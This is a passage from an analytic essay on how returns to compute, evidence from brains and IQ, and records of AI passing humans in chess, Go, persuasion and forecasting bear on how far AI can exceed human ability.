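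Ord also thinks Hoffmann's results show that compute must grow faster than a power law predicts, because the plotted loss bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. This is true of total loss, but a floor below which loss cannot fall is enough to produce such a bend. In Hoffmann's formula, the loss above that floor still follows a power law.

One possible reason scaling has still been worthwhile is that small falls in loss make new tasks possible. Chinchilla provides some evidence for this. It used about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but much less training data. The corrected formula predicts a loss only 1.3 percent lower for Chinchilla, yet it clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it improved on Gopher by more than 7 percent.

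Long tasks can magnify small differences in reliability. If a task has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it completes the whole task about 37 percent of the time, assuming errors are independent and can't be fixed. At 99.5 percent per step, it succeeds 61 percent of the time. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate. This helps explain why modest improvements can be valuable, but it doesn't reduce the compute they require. If halving the error rate per step took 49 times the compute, so would doubling the length of task the system can complete.

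Older projections from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, show how slowly test scores can rise with spending. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share of AI-written programs that pass their tests from about 65 to 75 percent. A budget of $1 billion would reach about 80 percent, and $1 trillion about 90 percent. Halving the failure rate from 20 to 10 percent would therefore take a thousand times the budget. Users had already beaten these pass rates by finding better ways to apply existing models.

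This suggests a second answer, that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given error. Kaplan's fit had implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data, but results from Hoffmann and colleagues favoured increasing both equally. According to the corrected formula, training a smaller model on more data, as with Chinchilla instead of Gopher, lowered error as much as using a little over twice the compute.

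Ord objects that such savings reduce the compute needed for every level by a constant factor and leave the curve just as steep. He is right, at least for savings of this kind, but constant factors multiply when developers gain new ones every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes six years, and a 49-fold increase takes about 20 months. This explains much of the paradox. Returns per unit of compute were poor, but developers started with small budgets and could multiply their effective compute quickly.

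Ord adds that a system's value need not track its loss. A system that could do half of all human work might justify a training run thousands of times larger than any before it. If revenue rises faster than cost, the revenue from each model can fund the next until power, chips or data run out. This is plausible, but scaling experiments can't test it because they measure prediction error, not what people will pay. It better explains why investors might accept steep costs than why the systems improved.

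### Hex, up to perfect play

Language-model loss has no point that marks human performance, and nobody knows exactly how low it can go. Board games have a clearer scale and endpoint. In 2021, Jones trained networks to play Hex entirely by playing against themselves, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, where an existing program, MoHex, can play perfectly. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, had every pair play 1,024 games, and compared the best versions with MoHex.

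For each board size, he plotted the highest Elo rating that any network reached with a given amount of compute. Each curve starts flat at random play, rises, and flattens again at perfect play. A single slope of about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute fitted the rising part for every board size. The best networks matched MoHex, so this trend continued almost to perfect play.

Jones found no sudden jumps and no sign that progress became much harder in the upper part of the curve's rise. But he assumed the rising part was a straight line, and he describes the overall shape as an S-curve, so his data are compatible with some rounding near the ends. He also didn't mark where human players would fall. The result is still evidence against a general rule that improvement must slow well before the limit.

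Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9 × 9 board needed over 100,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Fits to the results on small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones included more board sizes.

Jones noticed that a very simple game gives almost the same returns to compute as Hex. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of the time, close to the rate in Hex. Perhaps more compute mainly lets a network sample more strategies, though Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone tests other games.

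Hex has exact rules, unlimited practice games and a clear winner in every game. The networks also learned without human examples, so they couldn't get stuck at the level of those examples. Few kinds of work have all these features.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers now give language models some of the same kind of practice. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers usually do this after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text.

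Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran a controlled study that used over 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour on one AI chip. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems from the same collection and measured how often the model solved them as training continued. The pass rate R followed an S-curve when they plotted it against the logarithm of compute:

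R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. In their largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and their prediction for the next 50,000 closely matched the results.

Their best method had an estimated ceiling of a 61 percent pass rate, and B was about 2 in a set of shorter runs. At that value of B, going from 20 to 80 percent of the possible gain takes only about four times as much compute. Returns are good until the curve nears its ceiling, where further training adds almost nothing.

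The ceiling depends on the model and the method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in one part of the network raised it from 52 to 61 percent. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model had a higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. So when one training run levels off, developers may still be able to improve performance by changing something else, but they can't predict from that run's curve how much effort the change will take.

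Improvement on one kind of problem also transfers unevenly to others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. They also found that curves fitted early in training predicted later performance more reliably for some training problems and test subjects than for others. A predictable curve for mathematics is therefore weak evidence about the effort needed to improve at other tasks.

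### Longer thinking at inference

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make use of longer reasoning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares the returns from spending compute on this training with those from spending it on longer reasoning. He starts from two graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, against the logarithm of compute.

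On one graph, 100 times as much inference compute raises accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent. On the other, 100 times as much reinforcement-learning compute raises it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that slope, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. A later OpenAI graph covering o1 and its successor o3 is roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

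The rise from 20 to 80 percent multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16. Inference compute grows roughly as the odds raised to the power 1.7, and reinforcement-learning compute roughly as the odds raised to the power 3.3. Both relationships are polynomial over this range. Their exponents are much smaller than the 20 in Kaplan's law, but the measures of performance are too different for a direct comparison.

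Ord argues that increasing reinforcement learning seemed to add little to the cost of training only because developers had used so little of it. If it makes up 1 percent of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase adds about 9 percent to the total. Once it equals pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025 he estimated that developers had increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that another millionfold increase was infeasible. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from scaling reinforcement learning.

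Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that many gains depend on longer reasoning but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on company graphs, without knowing the training details. Controlled experiments by Khatri and colleagues show that the slope can depend heavily on the method, with the best method's slope more than twice that of GRPO, a common alternative. Epoch AI notes that those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so they don't provide a better estimate for the largest models.

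Epoch AI's doubts seem justified. Ord's figures describe o1 and o3 on one type of test, and they don't establish a fixed rate at which inference compute can replace training compute. Reinforcement learning can also let a model do some tasks that the earlier model couldn't have done with any amount of extra inference. Ord's point about the small starting base is stronger because it doesn't depend on the exact slope.

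Jones let his trained Hex networks examine between 1 and 512 positions before each move. Each network's strength followed an S-curve as the search grew, so extra search eventually helped little unless the network itself improved.

Language models show a similar pattern when they make repeated attempts. Before reinforcement learning, Cheng's Qwen model solved 3.8 percent of problems in a planning task called BoxNet on a single attempt and only 34 percent with 1,024 attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, 100 attempts would have solved about 98 percent, so the model's chance of success on most problems must have been very close to zero. Training on mathematics raised the share solved with 1,024 attempts to 51 percent. On many other tests, especially in mathematics, training improved single-attempt results but reduced the number of problems solved with 1,024 attempts. Even where repeated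 attempts help, someone has to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones.

### Beyond the fitted range

A scaling law summarises the training runs it was fitted to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because slopes can differ between experimental conditions. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a leading hypothesis is that the exponents reflect patterns in the training data, and the way researchers prepare the data can change the exponents.

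Prediction errors also tend to grow with distance from the fitted range. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas on the same collections of training runs. In two of its comparisons, the error of Hoffmann's formula was about three and four times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. Such errors can mislead developers, as when they followed Kaplan's advice on model size and trained models that were too large for their data. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range but also cite cases where simple ones fail.

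Even if a scaling law held perfectly, we could infer little from it about how much effort it takes to exceed human ability. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, much of it written by people, and no point on the curve corresponds to an expert doctor or a good manager. A model might also need much less compute to imitate an average expert's writing than to discover something no expert knows, and this difference could be invisible in the average loss.

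Reinforcement learning gets closer to this problem because a model can find solutions that its training text didn't contain. But Khatri and colleagues ran their experiments on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A company strategy may take years to show results, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded. Researchers could still fit a curve to human ratings of such work, but they would be measuring how much effort it takes to please the raters, who may be unable to recognise work better than their own.

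## Evidence from brains and from differences between people

AI scaling curves don't show where human ability lies, so it helps to look at brains, the only existing case of general intelligence at several levels, from apes to exceptional scientists. Brain measurements show how much extra hardware separates one level from another, but not how much effort it took to find the better design, because that design came from evolution.

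### Chimpanzees and humans

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, compared with an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee and 33 billion in a gorilla. The difference is smaller in the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain that is most important for reasoning. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the human cortex at 16 billion neurons, and *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates 8 billion for the chimpanzee. Total counts can mislead, because only 5.6 billion of an elephant's roughly 250 billion neurons are in the cortex.

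Apart from its size, the human brain looks like that of other primates. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass and proportions expected of a primate with that many neurons. A threefold increase in neurons is small compared with the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was about 70-fold, although neurons and training compute are different quantities.

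### Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2013) uses this history to argue that an AI working on its own design could improve very quickly. Human brains are around four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks this "tells us very little", because most of the gap in ability probably comes from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size had been enough, humans would have evolved much sooner. He therefore rejects the simpler argument that extra hardware must bring enormous gains because a slightly larger brain turned an ape into a human.

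He concludes that the path from the early human relative Australopithecus to modern humans took about five million years of improvements in algorithms but far less than a hundredfold increase in hardware. He uses this to argue against theories in which steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware.

Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 percent, and extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy for other organs. Hominid brains grew instead, so he infers that larger brains still improved thinking noticeably, and that better thinking still improved survival and reproduction.

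Yudkowsky's last argument is that if returns had diminished steeply, each improvement should have taken evolution much longer than the one before. He thinks the record of brain sizes, tools and campfires instead looks linear or slightly faster than linear. He adds that other species should in that case have nearly caught up, with chimpanzees perhaps using a simple form of language by now.

The energy argument is the most convincing of these because it doesn't need a scale of intelligence. But it shows only that the returns were worth the energy at the brain sizes our ancestors had, and Yudkowsky agrees that it doesn't tell us how large those returns were. The argument from pace does need a scale, since whether progress looks linear depends on how we score stone tools and sentences. Selection for intelligence may also have strengthened over time, in which case steady progress would have taken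 increasing effort. Yudkowsky considers this likely, but replies that even strong selection didn't produce a radically new kind of brain. Evolution is slow to build complex designs because a mutation has to spread through a population before others that depend on it become useful.

The claim about exponential hardware is also weaker than it seems, because a fourfold increase is two doublings. If each level of intelligence took twice as much hardware as the last, humans would be two levels above chimpanzees, and we can't determine from the fossil record whether the real gap is two levels or twenty. But the comparison rules out any theory in which a gap this wide must take a hundred times the hardware.

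### Culture, energy and birth

Much of the gap between what people and chimpanzees have achieved, such as going to the Moon, may come from outside individual brains. There are far more people, and they pass on knowledge through speech and writing. Yudkowsky discusses the objection that sharing knowledge was a one-time gain, which a more intelligent machine couldn't repeat. He replies that people may have only just begun to benefit from it, since they can't copy skills directly between minds as AI systems could. A critic could answer that the first small amount of sharing brought most of the benefit, but Yudkowsky then asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had.

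This objection weakens the inference from brains to AI. A fair comparison of the brains would need a chimpanzee and a person who had learned nothing from other people, and no ethical experiment could arrange that. But culture can't explain the whole gap, because chimpanzees that grow up among people still don't learn algebra.

Another objection is that human brains stopped growing, and Neanderthals may even have had larger ones. If more neurons kept bringing large gains, we might expect evolution to have kept adding them. But larger brains need more energy, and larger heads make birth more dangerous. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, so a brain with three times as many neurons as ours would use about 60 percent as much energy as the whole body does now. AI developers also have to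 pay for electricity, but these biological limits don't stop them from building larger data centres.

Researchers disagree about how strongly such costs limited our ancestors. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* points out that an influential model of the energy limit was based on the feeding habits of mostly plant-eating primates, and did not account for early humans eating more meat and fat. Yudkowsky doubts that head size was a firm limit, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived giving birth to them. He concludes that selection for larger brains has recently been weak. But it may have been weak only because greater intelligence stopped leading to more children. John von Neumann, for example, had one child, though many colleagues considered him the most intelligent person they knew.

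Existing human gene variants could also produce someone more intelligent than anyone so far. A commenter on Econlib (2013) noted that nobody carries all the variants that raise intelligence, and that a person who did would be well beyond anyone on record.

### Brain volume and test scores

Comparing people with each other avoids some of these problems, because they share the same basic brain design and nearly all have language. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies that scanned people's brains and tested their intelligence, covering 194 separate samples and more than 26,000 people. The correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, so volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Different ways of selecting and analysing the data gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37.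 *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.28 from a single study of 18,426 people in Britain.

A correlation of 0.24 means that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 3.6 IQ points higher on average. If a standard deviation is about 10 percent of brain volume, and each further 10 percent added the same number of points, doubling brain size would add about 26 points and a tenfold increase would add about 87. This is only an illustration, because it extends a weak correlation far beyond the size of any human brain, and factors such as childhood nutrition could affect both brain size and scores.

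Most differences in IQ must therefore have other causes. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (Beren, 2022) presents this as a puzzle for anyone who applies AI scaling laws to brains. People's brains differ in size by less than a factor of two, and under Kaplan's law, doubling a model's parameters lowers its loss by only about 5 percent. Counts of cortical neurons vary slightly more, by factors of about 2 to 2.5 in the three studies that *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares, though some of this variation may be measurement error.

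A reader of the forum version of *Scaling laws vs individual differences* suggested that individual brains are like computers with different faults, such as chips that run at the wrong speed or multiply incorrectly. These faults would average out when we compare species, but could hide the effect of brain size when we compare individuals. If so, exceptional people may have fewer faults, and an AI system that never had those faults could not improve in the same way.

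### Achievement at the top of the range

Higher ability is useful only if it brings better results. In *The IQ threshold hypothesis*, Stewart-Williams rejects the popular idea that achievement stops rising with IQ above about 120.

Much of the evidence against this comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed more than 5,000 people and that Lubinski and Benbow (2006) reviewed after 35 years. Researchers found participants for the first three groups by giving children under 13 the mathematics section of the SAT, a college admissions test (Park, 2008). These participants were all in the top 1 percent for their age. Robertson and colleagues (2010) divided 2,385 of them into quarters by score and compared their achievements at least 25 years later.

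| Outcome | Odds for the top quarter relative to the bottom quarter |
|---|---|
| Doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 18.2 |
| Tenure in one of these fields at a top-50 university | 7.7 |
| At least one patent | 6.1 |
| At least one publication in one of these fields | 5.9 |
| Income in the top 5 percent | 3.3 |
| Any doctorate, including medicine and law | 2.7 |

If 2 percent of the bottom quarter held a patent, for example, odds 6.1 times as high would mean that about 11 percent of the top quarter held one. Achievement clearly keeps rising within the top 1 percent. Part of the effect comes from people's choice of field, since the odds of earning a doctorate rise far more in science and mathematics than overall. Lubinski and Benbow found that spatial ability, interests and values also matter for scientific careers.

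Swedish data seem to show the opposite. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. The researchers think luck and social background probably explain much of this, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023).

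The two results are compatible because the Swedish study measures how able high earners are, not how much able people earn. If the very highest salaries depend mainly on luck or family, top earners can have fairly ordinary scores even though higher scores raise a person's expected income. The Swedish test also uses a nine-point scale whose top category covers roughly the best 4 percent, so it can't detect differences within the top 1 percent.

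The Swedish plateau may not hold elsewhere. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary draft, used test scores for 476,000 Finnish men and found no plateau. The average score rose by 8 percentiles between men at the 80th percentile of earnings and those at the 90th, and by another 12 between the 90th and the top 1 percent. Terviö couldn't explain the difference from Sweden. He also found that average earnings rose with ability throughout the range. In Finnish research that he cites, about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median.

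### Are extreme levels of intelligence plausible?

Some writers conclude that intelligence far beyond the human range would take an impractical amount of resources. For example, the forum post described earlier proposes that every 50 IQ points take about ten times the effective compute, so going from IQ 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases. Its author guesses that hardware efficiency and algorithms could each supply about five of these before reaching their limits, which leaves eight to come from more power and other resources. Training data would also have to grow tenfold about nine times. On these assumptions, even a computer that used all the Sun's energy couldn't get much beyond IQ 2,000.

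The exchange rate of 50 points is very uncertain. The author cites a test on which AI systems' IQ scores rose by 15 to 20 points a year between 2024 and 2026, while effective compute grew about tenfold a year. At that rate, gaining 900 points would take 45 to 60 tenfold increases in effective compute. The author treats this rate as a lower bound on AI progress, because a system with uneven skills can improve greatly without raising its overall score much.

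The proposal also fits differences between people badly. At 50 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 90-point difference between two people would correspond to about 60 times as much compute, but their brains differ by a factor of about two. The author suggests that some brains use better algorithms or devote more of their neurons to abstract thought. Both explanations imply that intelligence can rise without more compute, so the rate of 50 points per tenfold increase can't be fixed.

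The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes the opposing argument that small differences in intelligence have very large effects near the top. In 1905, Albert Einstein proposed that light comes in discrete packets, explained the random motion of small particles and published special relativity. The post argues that he was only somewhat more intelligent than other leading physicists, and that his brain didn't need three times as much training compute as theirs.

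Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes how advantages in skill might multiply. If one programmer's plan has half as many steps as another's, and she completes each step in half the time, she finishes the project four times as fast. More layers of planning multiply the advantage further, so a worker who is 10 percent better at each of ten layers would be about 2.6 times as productive. The essay also allows that returns on complex problems might diminish not far above the level of talented people.

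Einstein's record is weak evidence for a jump in absolute ability. One reader of the forum post objected that someone slightly ahead of everyone else can make many discoveries first and get most of the credit. Others suggested that he had unusual creativity rather than more general intelligence, or that the discoveries within reach of such a mind have since become scarcer. Another reader pointed out that evolution never optimised people for abstract physics, so a lucky variation could help a lot. Developers already optimise AI for abstract problems, which may leave less to gain from small adjustments.

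### What IQ can and cannot measure

Both sides also rely on IQ or standard deviations, which come from ranking people. Test makers compare people of the same age and fit their scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 is roughly the top 2 percent, and 145 the top 0.1 percent. Going from 100 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 130 to 160. Ranking all 8 billion people alive would give the highest scorer an IQ of about 195, so a score of 1,000 has no meaning as a rank.

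The claim about Einstein has the same problem. A one-point lead in IQ measures how much rarer a person's ability is, but not how much better he is at physics. Einstein may have been much better at physics than others who ranked only slightly below him.

Some newer tests go beyond ranking people by modelling each person's chance of answering each question correctly. The logarithmic proposal relies on the close agreement between these scores and ordinary IQ from about 70 to 145. But too few people score above 145 to show whether the agreement continues. Also, as with Elo ratings, effort that grows exponentially with the score can grow polynomially with the odds of success.

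Terviö's Finnish data show how much the choice of scale matters. When he plotted earnings percentiles against ability percentiles, the relation was almost a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability. When he used earnings in euros instead, for the same men and test scores, the rise near the top looked much steeper.

Brain sizes can be compared without an IQ scale. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann's brain was less than twice the size of an average person's, although his scientific output was far more than twice as large. AI that matches an average person may therefore not need many times more hardware to match an exceptional one, if developers can find out what to change. Finding out could still take a lot of effort, since von Neumann was one among billions of people. But a developer who finds such a design can copy it, and so needs to search only once.

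## Fields where AI has passed the best humans

Several fields have records of machines progressing past the best people, which evidence from brains can't show. If human ability were close to a natural limit, or if effort rose sharply near human level, progress should have slowed as machines caught up. These records measure progress in years, and developers' computers improved greatly over the same period, so the records are better evidence of whether progress slowed than of how much effort each gain took.

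### Crossing the human range

| Field | Machines at beginner level | Level with the best people | Years between | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | perfect play found in 2007 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | over 650 more Elo points by 2020 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | large gain within months |
| ImageNet (naming the objects in photographs) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | slower gains up to 2020 |

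Chess has the most detailed record. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, a program played at about 800 Elo in 1957, a typical rating for a human beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above Magnus Carlsen's 2882, the highest rating any person has achieved. In July 2020 the best program was rated 3558.

These figures imply gains of about 43 Elo points a year before 2006 and 47 a year afterwards. The 1957 rating is doubtful, since AI Impacts couldn't trace its original source. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's list provides a more reliable starting point. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, it begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631. From there, progress averaged 58 points a year until 2006. On that baseline, chess programs improved a little more slowly once they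 had passed people. By 2020, their lead over Carlsen's peak was about a third of the range from a beginner to Carlsen.

Steady Elo gains took exponentially growing computation as well as better algorithms, both before and after machines passed the best players. The program at the top of the list in 1984 ran on a 4 MHz processor, and the one in 2020 ran on a 3.6 GHz processor that also did far more in each cycle. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50 percent of recent progress to faster hardware and the rest to better algorithms. Nothing in the record suggests that gains near human level took especially large effort.

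In Go, progress just above human level was very fast. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the crossing to May 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. By October, a new version that had learned only by playing against itself had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke, a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months.

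In draughts, programs did reach a ceiling. The program Chinook became champion in 1994 after drawing six games with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill. It never beat him, so AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes it as close to the best player rather than clearly better. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. After that, programs could improve only at exploiting weaker opponents' mistakes.

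Progress also slowed on ImageNet, where a system has five guesses at what each photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports error rates of 28.2 percent for the best system in 2010, 15.3 percent in 2012 and 4.5 percent in 2015. Gains in percentage points had to shrink after that, because only 4.5 points were left. The human benchmark comes from only one person, who practised on a few hundred images and then labelled 1,500 with an error rate of 5.1 percent. The "beginners" were five people with a median error of 19 percent. Few people train seriously at this task, so the three-year crossing from beginner to best human covers a much narrower range of skill than the crossings in chess and Go.

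People have also learned from the machines that beat them. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players and argue that AI has improved human play. The blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* discusses similar research on Go by Shin and colleagues. If the best players could still improve by studying a machine's games, they had not been near even the limit of human ability.

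### How much room a task leaves

How far a machine can surpass people depends partly on the task's headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, because any careful adult can play it perfectly. Nobody knows how much is left in chess. On a forum for chess programmers, the thread *Top programs get today 3-5 elo from core doubling* reports in its title a very small gain from extra hardware. One participant noted that the best programs of a few years earlier drew nearly all their games against themselves and looked almost perfect, yet newer programs had a measurable edge over them. A forum thread is weak evidence, but this one illustrates how easily people can mistake the limit of a method for the limit of the task.

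A test can also leave less room for improvement than the task it represents. If the best expert scores 95 percent on an exam, no system can lead by more than 5 percentage points. Two systems with perfect scores may still differ enormously in ability, since one may have barely managed the hardest question while the other found it trivial. A perfect score therefore gives only a lower bound on ability, and we can't tell from a plateau near 100 percent whether ability has stopped growing.

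A system that beats people on a test doesn't necessarily beat them at the task. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (January 2024) reported that people still recognised objects better in real use, almost nine years after a system had passed the human benchmark on ImageNet. It attributed this partly to the lack of any measure of how difficult an image is for people.

### The case for low headroom

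In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many valuable tasks are more like noughts and crosses than chess, in that they leave little room to improve on skilled human performance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think performance at these tasks is limited more by the unpredictability of events and the resistance of audiences than by the limits of human thinking.

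In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a related argument about long-term planning in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They expected AI to surpass people at writing software, designing products and much of scientific discovery, where the goals are short-term because others can judge each program or design on its merits once it is finished. A company's leader, by contrast, has to choose a strategy whose value may not be clear for years, and the outcome depends on many other people who are hard to predict. Barak and Edelman think such situations are chaotic, like the weather, and that beyond some point even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

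They illustrate this with two hypothetical firms. In one, AI advisers simulate the effects of possible decisions, and a human chief executive chooses among them. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a strategy too intricate for anyone to explain, so the owners have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage. They argue that an AI planner should be compared with a person who has good AI tools, not with a person alone.

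As evidence, they cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance test. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. But the same data also support the opposite view, since executives' average scores rose with firm size, from 0.4 standard deviations in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest. Boards may also choose executives for their contacts or confidence, so an average score shows whom firms hire more than how much a better planner could achieve.

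Chaos is a sound reason to expect a limit to planning, but it doesn't establish where the limit is. People may plan well short of it. Small advantages in many decisions could also add up to a large one, even if no single strategy reached far into the future.

### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman were also sceptical that AI could become exceptionally good at manipulating people. They argued that superior intelligence helps little with this, as when an adult tries to talk a child out of a toy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder form of persuasion in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

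In the main experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of participants who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

The human opponents were chosen for their skill. The "selected laypeople" came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 competitors in a persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers were professionals who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

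| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI led the coached debaters by almost as much as the debaters led random members of the public. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as AI's average. For coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance, so this brief training didn't help them the way years of machine analysis may have helped chess players.

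In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage to the length and speed of its messages. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

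This supports part of the low-headroom view. Sentence for sentence, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared debater, although a system trained specifically to write short messages might do better. But people can't write 294 words in under a second, so the AI has a real advantage in text. That advantage might shrink in speech, where reading one such message aloud would take about two minutes.

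The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any share of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with having an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

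Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Giving a few pence to a good cause also hardly goes against a person's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is therefore still largely untested, but these experiments do contradict the broader idea that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be.

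### Forecasting

In forecasting, the best AI systems have caught up with the best people but haven't clearly passed them. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Turning an ordinary commercial language model into a winning forecaster therefore cost very little, though AI companies had spent vastly more on the underlying models.

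These placings don't show that AI is better than the best forecasters, who may not have entered. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, compares such contests to exhibition matches. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a stricter comparison. In July the institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.

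Metaculus also runs direct comparisons, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie.

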